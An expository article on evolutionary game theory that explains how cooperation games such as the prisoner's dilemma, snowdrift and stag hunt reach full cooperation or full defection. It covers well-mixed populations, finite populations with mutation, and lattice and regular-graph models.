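# Bistability in cooperation games on networks: when a population ends in full cooperation or full defection

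## Games, strategies and the possible end states

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Much of the field concerns cooperation. A cooperator gives up some payoff to benefit a partner, while a defector does not, and players tend to adopt whichever behaviour has earned higher payoffs. The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, in which every player is equally likely to meet every other. Other models place the players on a network, whose links, or ties, determine who plays with whom. In many of these models the ties are adaptive, meaning that players drop some partners and find others depending on how the partners behave or what they earn.

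Populations with adaptive ties often end in a pure state, with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting, even though the same game in a well-mixed population may settle at a mixture of the two or lose its cooperators. One possible reason is bistability: both pure states are stable under the same parameters, and the one the population reaches depends on where it starts. Other explanations are possible, and a plot of simulation results often looks the same under all of them. The well-mixed case is a good place to learn the difference, because a few lines of algebra are enough to determine whether the game is bistable.

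### Four games

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward). If both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S (the "sucker's payoff") and the defector receives T (the temptation). Players do better when both cooperate than when both defect, so R is larger than P.

A player's incentive to cooperate rather than defect is R − T against a cooperator and S − P against a defector. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) calls the two obstacles to cooperation greed and fear. Players are greedy when T exceeds R, because they would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate with one, and fearful when S is less than P, because cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too.

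The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, so defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. The snowdrift game has only greed. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck. The best choice is to do the opposite of the other driver. The stag hunt has only fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry, so the best choice is to do the same as the partner. Games of this kind are also called coordination games. The harmony game has neither greed nor fear, so cooperating is always the better choice.

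Many models use the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator loses c and the partner gains b, with b larger than c. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, so R − T and S − P both equal −c.

### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators in an infinite well-mixed population. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so cooperators earn on average

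f = Rx + S(1 − x)

and defectors earn

g = Tx + P(1 − x).

The replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, take as their starting point, makes a strategy grow in proportion to its advantage over the population average. The average is xf + (1 − x)g. Subtracting it from f leaves (1 − x)(f − g), and so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g), with f − g = (S − P)(1 − x) + (R − T)x.

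The factor x(1 − x) is zero in the two pure states and positive everywhere else, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of f − g. This difference is linear in x, going from S − P when there are no cooperators to R − T when there are no defectors. It therefore crosses zero at most once, which leaves four cases, setting aside exact ties.

| R − T | S − P | Game | Where a mixed population ends |
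|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | Prisoner's dilemma | Full defection |
| positive | positive | Harmony | Full cooperation |
| negative | positive | Snowdrift | A stable mixture |
| positive | negative | Stag hunt | Either pure state, depending on the start |

Only the signs decide the type of outcome. The sizes of the payoffs affect how fast the population moves and, in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, where the line crosses zero. The crossing is at

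m = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P).

In a snowdrift game, m is a stable mixed equilibrium in which cooperators and defectors both persist. In a stag hunt, m is an unstable tipping point between the initial states that lead to full defection and those that lead to full cooperation.

In a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, R − T = 1 and S − P = −2, so f − g = 3x − 2 and the tipping point is 2/3. With 70 per cent cooperators, a cooperator gets 2.8 on average and a defector 2.7, so cooperation spreads to everyone. With 60 per cent, the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, and cooperation disappears. Full cooperation gives each player 4 and full defection only 2, yet two thirds of the possible starting points lead to full defection. Defection is therefore "risk dominant", game theorists' term for the strategy that takes over from the larger range of starting points.

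In a snowdrift game, both drivers get a benefit b if either shovels. A lone shoveller bears the full cost c, while two shovellers split it. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, used b = 1 and c = 0.8. That gives R = 0.6, S = 0.2, T = 1 and P = 0, so f − g = 0.2 − 0.6x, and the population settles at one third cooperators from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Everyone then earns 1/3, compared with 0.6 if everyone shovelled.

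In the donation game, f − g is −c whatever the share of cooperators. The benefit b cancels out because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive it. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, point out the same cancellation in their comparison case, where everyone has ties to everyone. A well-mixed donation game can therefore have neither a mixture nor a tipping point. If a network model with donation payoffs has either, another feature of the model must be causing it, usually assortment, which means that cooperators meet cooperators more often than they would at random.

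The list of four outcomes also assumes that f − g is a straight line. In games among larger groups, f − g can curve and cross zero more than once. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, studied groups of five contributing to a common pool, where each extra contribution may be worth more or less than the last, at random. Besides the four outcomes in the table, they found a fifth, in which the population is bistable between a stable mixture and full cooperation rather than between two pure states. For one of their parameter sets, solving the equation puts the mixture at about 22 per cent cooperators and the tipping point at about 68 per cent.

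### Copying the more successful

The replicator equation leaves out how anyone comes to change strategy. Most of the network models use a rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, call pairwise comparison. Draw two players at random. If one is a cooperator and the other a defector, the defector becomes a cooperator with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(payoff of cooperator − payoff of defector)]),

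and otherwise the cooperator becomes a defector. This formula is the Fermi function, borrowed from statistical physics, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0 the players might as well toss a coin. As β grows without limit, the better-paid player wins every time, however small the margin.

In the stag hunt above, with 90 per cent cooperators, cooperation has a payoff 0.7 higher than defection. The chance that a mixed pair turns into two cooperators is then about 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.999 at β = 10. The strategy with the lower payoff can still be copied, and at low β this happens nearly half the time.

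In a very large population these accidents average out. The share of cooperators moves according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(f − g)/2],

where tanh is an S-shaped function with the same sign as its argument. For small β this is the replicator equation again, only slower. For any positive β the resting points are in the same places and have the same stability. So in an infinite well-mixed population selection strength affects the pace and leaves the end states alone. In small populations and on networks that is no longer true, and β can change the result.

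Values of β from different papers are hard to compare because some models use total payoffs in the formula and others use averages. Santos and colleagues used a small β of 0.005, but their players sum payoffs over 30 ties on average, so a difference of 0.1 per tie enters the formula as 3.

### How fast the ties change

When ties can change as well as strategies, the model has two timescales. Tie speed is the typical time between strategy changes divided by the typical time between tie changes, so a high value means that ties change quickly relative to strategies. Almost every paper writes this ratio differently.

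Santos and colleagues use W for the ratio of tie steps to strategy steps. At each step of their simulation, a strategy update happens with probability 1/(1 + W); otherwise a player may try to rewire a tie. Ties therefore get W/(1 + W) of the steps, or 80 per cent at W = 4. Pacheco and colleagues use separate time scales, Ts for strategies and Ta for ties, so Ts/Ta is large when ties change quickly. Their text and a figure caption give the same numerical range, once for Ts/Ta and once for Ta/Ts, so it is safer to check the direction against the limiting cases. Equal ratios don't mean the same thing in the two models, because Pacheco and colleagues have the whole population revise its strategies at once, while Santos and colleagues revise one player at a time. Russell and colleagues represent fast ties by letting a time constant τ go to zero.

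*A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross, 2009) uses a fourth notation, the rewiring probability p. Each step of the model picks one tie, which rewires with probability p; otherwise one of the two players copies the other. A rewiring changes one tie, while a player who switches strategy changes the type of every tie they have, about 20 in the simulations. The two processes therefore affect ties at the same rate only when p = 20/21, or roughly 0.95, rather than when p = 0.5.

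The outcome can depend on four quantities: how fast ties change, how strong selection is, how long ties last, and the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c. If ties change very slowly, the network is effectively frozen. If they change very fast, they reach a balance before anyone changes strategy, which can be equivalent to playing a different game in a well-mixed population. Selection strength ranges from random choice to always copying the better-paid player. Tie lifetimes can differ between two cooperators, two defectors or one of each, and they matter mostly when ties between cooperators outlast the rest. The ratio b/c has no influence on the well-mixed donation game, but it has a considerable influence once cooperators receive more than their random share of the benefits.

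### Three ways to finish in a pure state

If a simulation ends with everyone cooperating, the population may be bistable and have started above the tipping point, as in a stag hunt that starts with 70 per cent cooperators. Alternatively, cooperation may be dominant, meaning that every mix of cooperators and defectors ends in full cooperation, as in the harmony game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant and every mix ends in full defection.

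The third possibility is chance. Players who copy others can adopt only strategies that are still present, so once the last defector becomes a cooperator, defection cannot return unless mutation, a random change of strategy, reintroduces it. Without mutation, full cooperation and full defection are therefore absorbing states, which a random process cannot leave once it has entered them. As Traulsen and colleagues stress, a finite population playing the snowdrift game must eventually reach one of these states, although the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the average time this takes grows exponentially with both population size and selection strength, so in a large population an observer would see only the mixture.

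An absorbing state need not be stable. In the snowdrift game, full cooperation is absorbing, but if one defector is added, defection spreads because T exceeds R. Zschaler and colleagues found that full cooperation on their network is absorbing in a finite population but is a saddle in the equations for a very large one. A population approaches a saddle from some directions and moves away from it in others.

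Published graphs can make these outcomes hard to tell apart. Santos and colleagues started their runs with half the players cooperating and counted how many ended in full cooperation. This count cannot distinguish dominance of cooperation from bistability with a tipping point at, say, 35 per cent cooperators, since nearly every run would end in full cooperation either way. For runs that had not reached full cooperation or full defection after 10⁸ generations, they recorded the average share of cooperators instead. A value of one half could then mean that the runs settled into a steady half-and-half mixture, or that half ended in full cooperation and half in full defection.

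More simulations would usually show why some runs end in full cooperation and others in full defection. If there is a tipping point, runs that start with different shares of cooperators will reveal it, and the switch between outcomes will get sharper as the population grows. If the population reaches a pure state by chance, the time to get there will rise steeply with population size. Adding a few defectors to a fully cooperative population directly tests whether that state is stable.

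### Where a second stable state can come from

The prisoner's dilemma has one stable state, full defection. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) sorts the ways a population can leave this state into three kinds, by how they affect the fixed points of the replicator equation.

In equilibrium displacement, the end states move. Mutation causes this because, if players occasionally switch strategies at random, a population of defectors always contains a few cooperators. In equilibrium selection, the pure states stay where they were but gain or lose stability because the payoffs have changed enough to flip the sign of R − T or S − P. If S − P flips first, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game and cooperation rises gradually from zero. If R − T flips first, it becomes a stag hunt. A tipping point then appears at 100 per cent cooperators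 and moves down as R − T grows, but a population of defectors keeps defecting until some disturbance carries it past that point.

Repeated encounters are an example, in which the donation game continues for another round with probability w and cooperators stop helping a partner who has defected. Two paired cooperators each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) on average over the whole game, while a defector gets b only once from a cooperator. S − P stays at −c, but R − T becomes positive when w exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is w = 1/3. The tipping point falls to one half at w = 1/2 and to about 6 per cent at w = 0.9.

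Helbing and Lozano put indirect reciprocity, in which cooperators refuse to help known defectors, in the same group. Ito and Tanimoto (2018) report in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* that indirect reciprocity never changes the type of game. This looks wrong for at least the donation game, because their own payoff matrix gives R − T = qb − c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and this difference is positive when q > c/b.

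The order of the changes can also affect the outcome. Helbing and Lozano describe a route in which taxes turn the prisoner's dilemma first into a snowdrift game, then into a harmony game and finally into a stag hunt. The population is already at full cooperation by the last step, and the stag hunt keeps it there. A population of defectors that started with the same stag hunt would have kept defecting.

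Their third kind, equilibrium creation, adds new resting points and leaves the old ones exactly as stable or unstable as before. Helbing and Lozano's example is group pressure that rewards mutual cooperation or penalises exploiting a cooperator. The pressure is strongest when everybody defects and fades to nothing as everybody comes to cooperate. In the donation game it changes the advantage of cooperating from −c to

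f − g = −c + 2Kx(1 − x),

where K is the strength of the pressure. This is a curve instead of a straight line, and once K exceeds 2c it crosses zero twice. At K = 3.125c the crossings are at 20 and 80 per cent cooperators. Starts below 20 per cent end in full defection; all other mixed starts, apart from the tipping point itself, end at 80 per cent cooperation.

As K grows, the tipping point moves towards zero and the mixture towards full cooperation. At K = 100c they are at about 0.5 and 99.5 per cent. Full defection is still stable at every finite K, although the range of starting points that lead to it shrinks as K grows. Full cooperation is still unstable, because the pressure has disappeared by the time the population reaches it, so the first new defector faces none. On most plots, however, the result at K = 100c would look as if every starting point led to full cooperation. *Cooperation,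 Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) covers the different case of a permanent fine. If the fine is larger than T − R, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an ordinary stag hunt, in which full cooperation is itself stable.

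## Finite populations in which anyone can meet anyone

Without mutation, a finite population of players who copy one another always ends in full cooperation or full defection. The probability of each outcome and the time taken to reach one depend on the game, and both can be calculated exactly for a well-mixed population.

### A random walk with two ends

Take N players, of whom j cooperate. Each step is a pairwise comparison in which only the first of the two players drawn may switch. With p again standing for the Fermi function, the number of cooperators rises by one with probability

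u(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × p

and falls by one with probability

d(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × (1 − p).

Mathematicians call such a process a birth-death chain. Write Δ(j) for a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when there are j cooperators. Dividing one probability by the other leaves

γ(j) = d(j)/u(j) = exp[−βΔ(j)],

so the direction of the walk depends only on the payoff difference and the selection strength. Payoffs here are averages over a player's N − 1 possible partners. Since nobody meets themselves, a cooperator has one cooperating partner fewer than a defector has, and in the donation game Δ is −c − b/(N − 1) instead of −c. The correction disappears in large populations.

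The absorbing states are j = 0 and j = N, where j is the number of cooperators and N is the population size. From any other state, there is a positive chance that the next j changes each remove a cooperator, leaving none. Let ε be the smallest chance, over all mixed starting states, that this happens within some fixed number of steps. The probability that the population is still mixed after m periods of that length is at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. This argument does not depend on the payoffs, so it holds for every game.

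A snowdrift population is certain to end in full cooperation or full defection only if β is finite. If players always copy the better-paid player, the number of cooperators can only rise when it is below the stable mixture and only fall when it is above, so it hovers around the mixture forever.

### The chance of each ending

Let φ(k) be the fixation probability of cooperation, the chance that k cooperators eventually take over. Traulsen and Hauert derive it by comparing neighbouring states. The chance of success from j must equal the average of the chances one step later, which gives

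φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)].

Each increment is γ(j) times the one before it. The increments have to add up to 1, since φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, and so

φ(k) = [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)⋯γ(k − 1)] / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)⋯γ(N − 1)].

When β = 0, every γ is 1 and φ(k) = k/N, so a population without selection ends in full cooperation with a probability equal to its starting share of cooperators.

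In the donation game, γ has the same value g at every step, so the formula simplifies to (g^k − 1)/(g^N − 1). Traulsen and colleagues analysed a prisoner's dilemma of this type with 20 players. They summed payoffs over all partners, so every defector earns 21 points more than every cooperator. At β = 0.01, g is about 1.23, and a population that starts with ten cooperators ends in full cooperation about 11 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the chance is below one in a billion. A few runs that end in full cooperation in a small population are therefore not evidence that full cooperation is stable.

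Chance can also protect cooperators from a strategy that earns more. In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1, β = 0.1 and 100 players, a single defector among 99 cooperators takes over only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, defectors happen to copy cooperators and defection dies out before it spreads far. Testing whether a cooperative state withstands defectors therefore requires many repeated trials.

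In a stag hunt, φ(k) rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the tipping point. In the game from the previous section (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 2), with 50 players and β = 1, the tipping point is at 34 cooperators. Populations that start with 30 cooperators reach full cooperation 16 per cent of the time, and those that start with 35 do so 60 per cent of the time. The transition thus extends several players to either side of the tipping point, and it narrows as β increases.

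A lone cooperator has almost no chance of taking over the population in this example. When selection is very weak, though, a single cooperator's chance in a stag hunt can exceed the 1/N expected without selection. According to Traulsen and Hauert, this happens in large populations if the tipping point is below one third.

### How long it takes

The same chain gives the average time to absorption, which the table below shows for populations that start with half their members cooperating, at β = 5. One generation is N steps, so each player gets one chance to switch per generation on average. The donation game has b = 1 and c = 0.8, and the stag hunt and the snowdrift game have the payoffs from the previous section.

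| Game | Usual end state | Generations, 50 players | Generations, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | Full defection | 5 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | Full defection | 5 | 5 |
| No payoff differences | Either, equally often | 70 | 140 |
| Snowdrift game | Full defection | 4,000 | 10 million |

The donation game, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game all end in full defection. Full defection is the only stable state in the donation game, and in the stag hunt the population started below the tipping point. In the snowdrift game full defection is unstable, and the population reaches it only after a very long run of chance losses of cooperators. If players revise their strategies once a day, the snowdrift game's mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts about 11 years with 50 players and nearly 30,000 years with 100.

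Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found the same pattern for a related process in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. They calculated that when a single mutant succeeds in taking over, the number of generations it takes grows like ln N if one strategy dominates or if the game is a stag hunt, like N if there is no selection, and exponentially with N in a snowdrift game. In a stag hunt, a lone mutant's strategy has to spread past the tipping point to take over. This is extremely unlikely, but it is quick when it happens, because a population that lingers on the way gets pushed back.

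The growth is exponential because the odds of successive steps multiply. Below the snowdrift mixture, cooperators earn more than defectors, so each downward step is less likely than the upward step that would undo it. The population loses its last cooperator only after a long series of these unfavourable steps. The product of the odds γ(j), from the mixture down to a single cooperator, is about 1 in 1,100 for 50 players and 1 in 4.7 million for 100. Doubling the population doubles the number of steps, which roughly squares the product.

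Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, give the growth rate for any snowdrift game under the Fermi rule. The logarithm of the time to reach full defection increases with population size as

βN(S − P)² / [2(T − R + S − P)],

and for full cooperation (T − R)² replaces (S − P)². In the example these are βN/30 and 2βN/15. The second is four times the first, so when the mixture finally collapses, it almost always collapses into defection, the pure state closer to it. The formula holds only when β is well above 1/N. With weaker selection than that, the population wanders to one end before the mixture has had much influence.

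Until the collapse, the number of cooperators fluctuates around the mixture with a nearly constant distribution, which Assaf and Mobilia call quasi-stationary. During this time, the starting share of cooperators stops affecting the outcome. In a 20-player snowdrift game, Traulsen and colleagues found that the chance of ending in full cooperation was nearly the same for any start between a quarter and three quarters cooperators, at about 15 per cent for β = 0.05 and about 2 per cent for β = 0.1. In a stag hunt, the chance varies with the starting share, which is the main influence on the outcome.

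In practice, a large snowdrift population remains a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Small simulations are more likely to mislead, because a computer can easily run 4,000 generations, and the final state would look exactly like that of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Adding mutation

Now suppose that a player who is due to revise mutates with a small probability μ. No state is absorbing any more, and over the long run the population spends a fixed share of its time at each number of cooperators. These shares form the long-run distribution, which does not depend on the starting point.

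*The Inherent Randomness of Evolving Populations* (2013) shows that the distribution of population states is concentrated at full defection in a prisoner's dilemma with rare mutation, and centres on a mixture of cooperators and defectors in a snowdrift-type game. In a stag hunt, the distribution can have two peaks, one near each pure state, with little in between. The population stays near one peak for a long time, then crosses the tipping point by chance and stays near the other.

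Two peaks can also appear without bistability. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* finds that, without selection, there are peaks at both pure states whenever the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), or just under 1 per cent for 100 players. Chance carries the population to one pure state, where it stays until the next mutant appears. Above that rate, the peaks merge into one in the middle. Increasing the population size at a fixed mutation rate should therefore remove peaks caused by drift, whereas peaks caused by a tipping point get narrower.

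If mutation is rare enough, each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears, and the population is nearly always in a pure state. Let ρC be the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρD the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Let s be the share of time spent in full cooperation. Over a long period the population must leave full cooperation as often as it returns, so

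s × μ × ρD = (1 − s) × μ × ρC, and therefore s = ρC / (ρC + ρD).

The mutation rate cancels out of the shares of time the population spends in each state. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove this for any number of strategies and calculate the shares from the probabilities that single mutants take over. They point out that the cancellation depends on equal mutation rates. If cooperators turn into defectors twice as often as the reverse, the ratio of time in full defection to time in full cooperation doubles.

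Under the Fermi rule the ratio of the two chances is simple:

ρC/ρD = exp{β[(N − 2)(R − P) − N(T − S)]/2}.

For the stag hunt with its tipping point at two thirds, this ratio is exp[−β(N + 4)/2]. At β = 0.1, the population spends 23 per cent of its time in full cooperation if it has 20 members, 6 per cent if it has 50, and 0.004 per cent if it has 200. The second peak still exists at 200 members, but it is too small to see on a plot. If S is 1 instead of 0, the tipping point moves to one half and the ratio becomes exp(−2β) for every population size. At β = 0.1, the population then spends 45 per cent of its time in full cooperation. So the two peaks are easy to see only if selection is weak, the population is small or neither strategy is clearly risk dominant.

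The long-run distribution can be the wrong guide to a population's first thousand generations, because a population can stay for a very long time in a state that takes up almost none of its long-run time. With 50 players and β = 1, a population playing the first of these stag hunts spends about two trillionths of its time in full cooperation. Yet only one in 16,000 single defectors overturns that state, so at a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent full cooperation lasts about 300,000 generations.

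*Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) studies how long populations take to reach the long-run distribution. This time matters in practice. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports that numerical results were sensitive to the initial state, although in theory the long-run distribution does not depend on it.

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) finds that a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is low enough for the formula for s to apply to every two-strategy game except those of the snowdrift type. For 100 players that is about 0.2 per cent. Snowdrift games need a rate below e^(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 players, because each mutant can start a mixture of the two strategies that lasts a very long time. At any mutation rate that could matter in practice, the formula would give full defection for these games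 while the actual population remained mixed.

### What simulations report

Most network models are too complicated for these formulas, so researchers simulate them many times and often count the runs that end in full cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues did this with 100 runs for each setting, starting each run with 50 cooperators among 100 players. The fraction of these runs that end in full cooperation estimates a single point on the fixation curve, φ(50), with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Even if none of the 100 runs ends in full cooperation, the true probability could be as high as 3 per cent.

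Repeating the count from other starting shares of cooperators gives a curve of the chance of ending in full cooperation. The curve's shape is much more informative than any one point. Without selection, it is a straight line. It has a step at the tipping point in a stag hunt and a plateau in a snowdrift game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it stays near zero unless almost everyone cooperates at the start.

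The quasi-stationary method keeps runs from ending in absorption. Whenever a run reaches a pure state, the program returns it to a state it visited earlier, chosen with probability proportional to the time the run spent there. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, used this method for 1,500 players who took part in both two-player and three-player games. They ran 400 simulations of 100,000 rounds each and averaged the last 10,000 rounds. In a snowdrift game, the method recovers the mix of cooperators and defectors that a small population would otherwise lose by chance. But it also removes the evidence of absorption, so researchers who use it should record how often the program restarts a run. Frequent restarts mean that the population does not stay mixed by itself.

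Changing the population size is probably the most informative check. In the stag hunt at β = 1, increasing the population from 50 to 500 players lowers the chance of full cooperation from 16 to 0.4 per cent when 60 per cent of players initially cooperate, and raises it from 60 to 89 per cent when 70 per cent do. Two sizes may not be enough to recognise a snowdrift game, though. Antal and Scheuring show that when such a game is close to the border with another type, absorption time starts to grow exponentially only in larger populations. In smaller ones, a mutant can even take over faster than it would without selection.

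An average over runs can hide whether individual runs ended in a mixture or in a pure state. Suppose 100 players start evenly split and there is no selection. A typical run reaches a pure state within a couple of hundred generations, and by the end half the runs are at full cooperation and half at full defection. But the expected share of cooperators is 50 per cent in every generation, so a graph of the average over many runs is flat, apart from sampling noise, and looks like a stable mixture. A stag hunt that starts exactly at its tipping point also gives a final average of about 50 per cent, as does a snowdrift game whose stable mixture is half cooperators.

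Averaging over different kinds of game can do the same. In one setting, Sadekar and colleagues found 50 per cent cooperation overall, but every player defected in the two-player games and cooperated in the three-player games.

A histogram of the final shares distinguishes these cases. If there is room for only one more number, the average of x(1 − x) over the runs also distinguishes them, where x is a run's final share of cooperators. This average is zero if every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, and close to 0.25 if every run settled near an even mixture.

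## Networks that do not respond to players' behaviour

In these models, players copy only their neighbours, and their behaviour does not affect who those neighbours are. Any difference from a well-mixed population must therefore come from the pattern of ties, so these models are the natural comparison for models with adaptive ties. A fixed pattern usually shifts the end state or preserves a mixture of cooperators and defectors. It can also create or remove bistability, but it does neither in the donation game under weak selection.

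### Clusters on a lattice

The best-known example is the lattice model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. In one version, players occupy the squares of a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours. Each player then copies the neighbour with the highest total payoff, if that total is higher than their own. Everyone does this at the same time, so chance plays no part after the starting arrangement. Mutual cooperation pays 1, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Since cooperating and defecting both earn 0 against a defector (S = P), players have a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, which makes this a mild version of the dilemma.

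A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and switches at once, but a block of cooperators can survive or grow. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) calculates the payoffs for a three-by-three block. The middle cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, this is less than 5, so the defector switches and the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, neither the defectors outside nor the cooperators switch. The cooperators all touch the middle player, whose payoff of 8 is still the highest nearby, so the block lasts forever.

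Blocks of defectors can also last. Suppose T is 1.5 and one player in a fully cooperative population defects. The defector earns 12, and all eight neighbours copy it. Each corner of the new block touches five cooperators and earns 7.5, which is more than the cooperators right beside it earn but less than the 8 earned one step further out, so the block stays at nine defectors. At this value of T, a block of cooperators also spreads through a population of defectors. A lattice that starts with a random arrangement ends up with both strategies.

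Segovia-Martin ran the model 1,000 times for each of 24 values of T. Each run had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, and lasted 100 steps. The final share of cooperators averaged 90 per cent at T = 1.5, 43 per cent at 1.6, 21 per cent at 1.65 and 0.02 per cent at 1.67, just past 5/3. Above 5/3, every surviving group of cooperators was a full rectangle at least three players wide, and about three quarters of the groups were three by three.

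At T = 1.7 there was less than one such rectangle for every four runs, so at least three quarters of the runs had ended in full defection. The others contained one or two frozen blocks. Both end states occurred under the same parameters, and no particular share of cooperators separates them. The outcome depends on whether the random start happens to produce a block that survives the first few steps. The figure of 21 per cent at T = 1.65 is less reliable as an end state, because about 65 groups per run were still changing when the simulation stopped.

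Cooperation falls in steps as T rises. For example, average cooperation is identical at T = 1.80 and T = 1.95. A cooperator's payoff is always a whole number and a defector's is a whole multiple of T, so the level of cooperation changes only when T passes a ratio such as 5/3 or 7/4.

Segovia-Martin also gave each player eight random partners instead of eight adjacent ones. Compact blocks hardly exist there, and the groups that survive at high T are mostly stars, in which one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours. The hub earns 8 and each of its neighbours can see that payoff, while a defector linked to only one player in the star earns T. A complete star is therefore safe for any T below 8, but few form. Between T = 1.6 and T = 1.95, runs ended with one to three stable groups on average, or 0.2 to 0.4 per cent cooperators. Cooperation also collapses at a lower T than on the lattice.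 At T = 1.45 it was 19 per cent, compared with 88 per cent on the lattice.

### The replicator equation with k neighbours

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak studied the opposite extreme, weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied. Their graphs are regular, meaning that every player has the same number of neighbours, k, with k greater than two. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with slightly better chances for those who earn more. Among people, this corresponds to someone dropping a strategy and copying a neighbour. Ohtsuki and Nowak tracked both the overall share of cooperators and how often each combination of strategies occurs among neighbouring players, a method called pair approximation.

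The result is the ordinary replicator equation with two altered payoffs. From the formula given in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, S becomes S + H and T becomes T − H, where

H = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

R − T and S − P therefore both increase by H. The graph of f − g against the share of cooperators is still a straight line with the same slope, but it is higher by H (or lower, if H is negative).

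In the donation game the line is flat to begin with, at −c, so it stays flat. Substituting the payoffs gives

f − g = k(b − kc) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

This is positive when b/c exceeds k and negative when it is less than k, whatever the share of cooperators. So one strategy dominates, and there is no mixture or tipping point.

When k = 4, c = 1 and b = 3, H is 0.6 and f − g is −0.4, so even a population with 99 per cent cooperators ends in full defection. Raising b to 5 makes H 1.4 and f − g +0.4, and the population then ends in full cooperation even if only 1 per cent are cooperators at the start. At b = 4 neither strategy has an advantage. As k grows, H approaches zero and f − g approaches −c, its value in a well-mixed population.

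Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had already found the same threshold for a single cooperator among defectors in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006). Players get their strategies from neighbours, so neighbours tend to share a strategy. When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, and so receives one extra b. It also gives up c for each of its k neighbours. The average advantage of one cooperating neighbour is the same whether cooperators are rare or common, so there is no tipping point.

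The rule depends heavily on the order of birth and death. Under birth-death updating, a player first reproduces with a probability that depends on payoff, and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour. H is then (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2), which equals −2c/(k − 2) in the donation game. The network therefore puts cooperators at a further disadvantage, because a player's closest competitors are now the neighbours who benefit from its cooperation. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that weak selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

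The theory is less complete for irregular graphs. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reports no analytical results for general random or scale-free networks, but notes that in simulations the average number of neighbours can sometimes replace k. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) covers ties of unequal strength, provided that each player's ties add up to the same total. An "effective degree" then measures how many neighbours a player has in practice.

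### Other games on the same graphs

In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the line slopes, so moving it up or down changes where it crosses zero. The table gives the results of both formulas for the snowdrift game and stag hunt from the first section, and for a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Setting | Donation game | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Full defection | Mixture, 33% cooperators | Tipping point at 67% |
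| Death-birth, k = 4 | Full cooperation | Mixture, 70% | Tipping point at 43% |
| Death-birth, k = 3 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation | Tipping point at 25% |
| Birth-death, k = 4 | Full defection | Mixture, 17% | Tipping point at 83% |
| Birth-death, k = 3 | Full defection | Full defection | Full defection |

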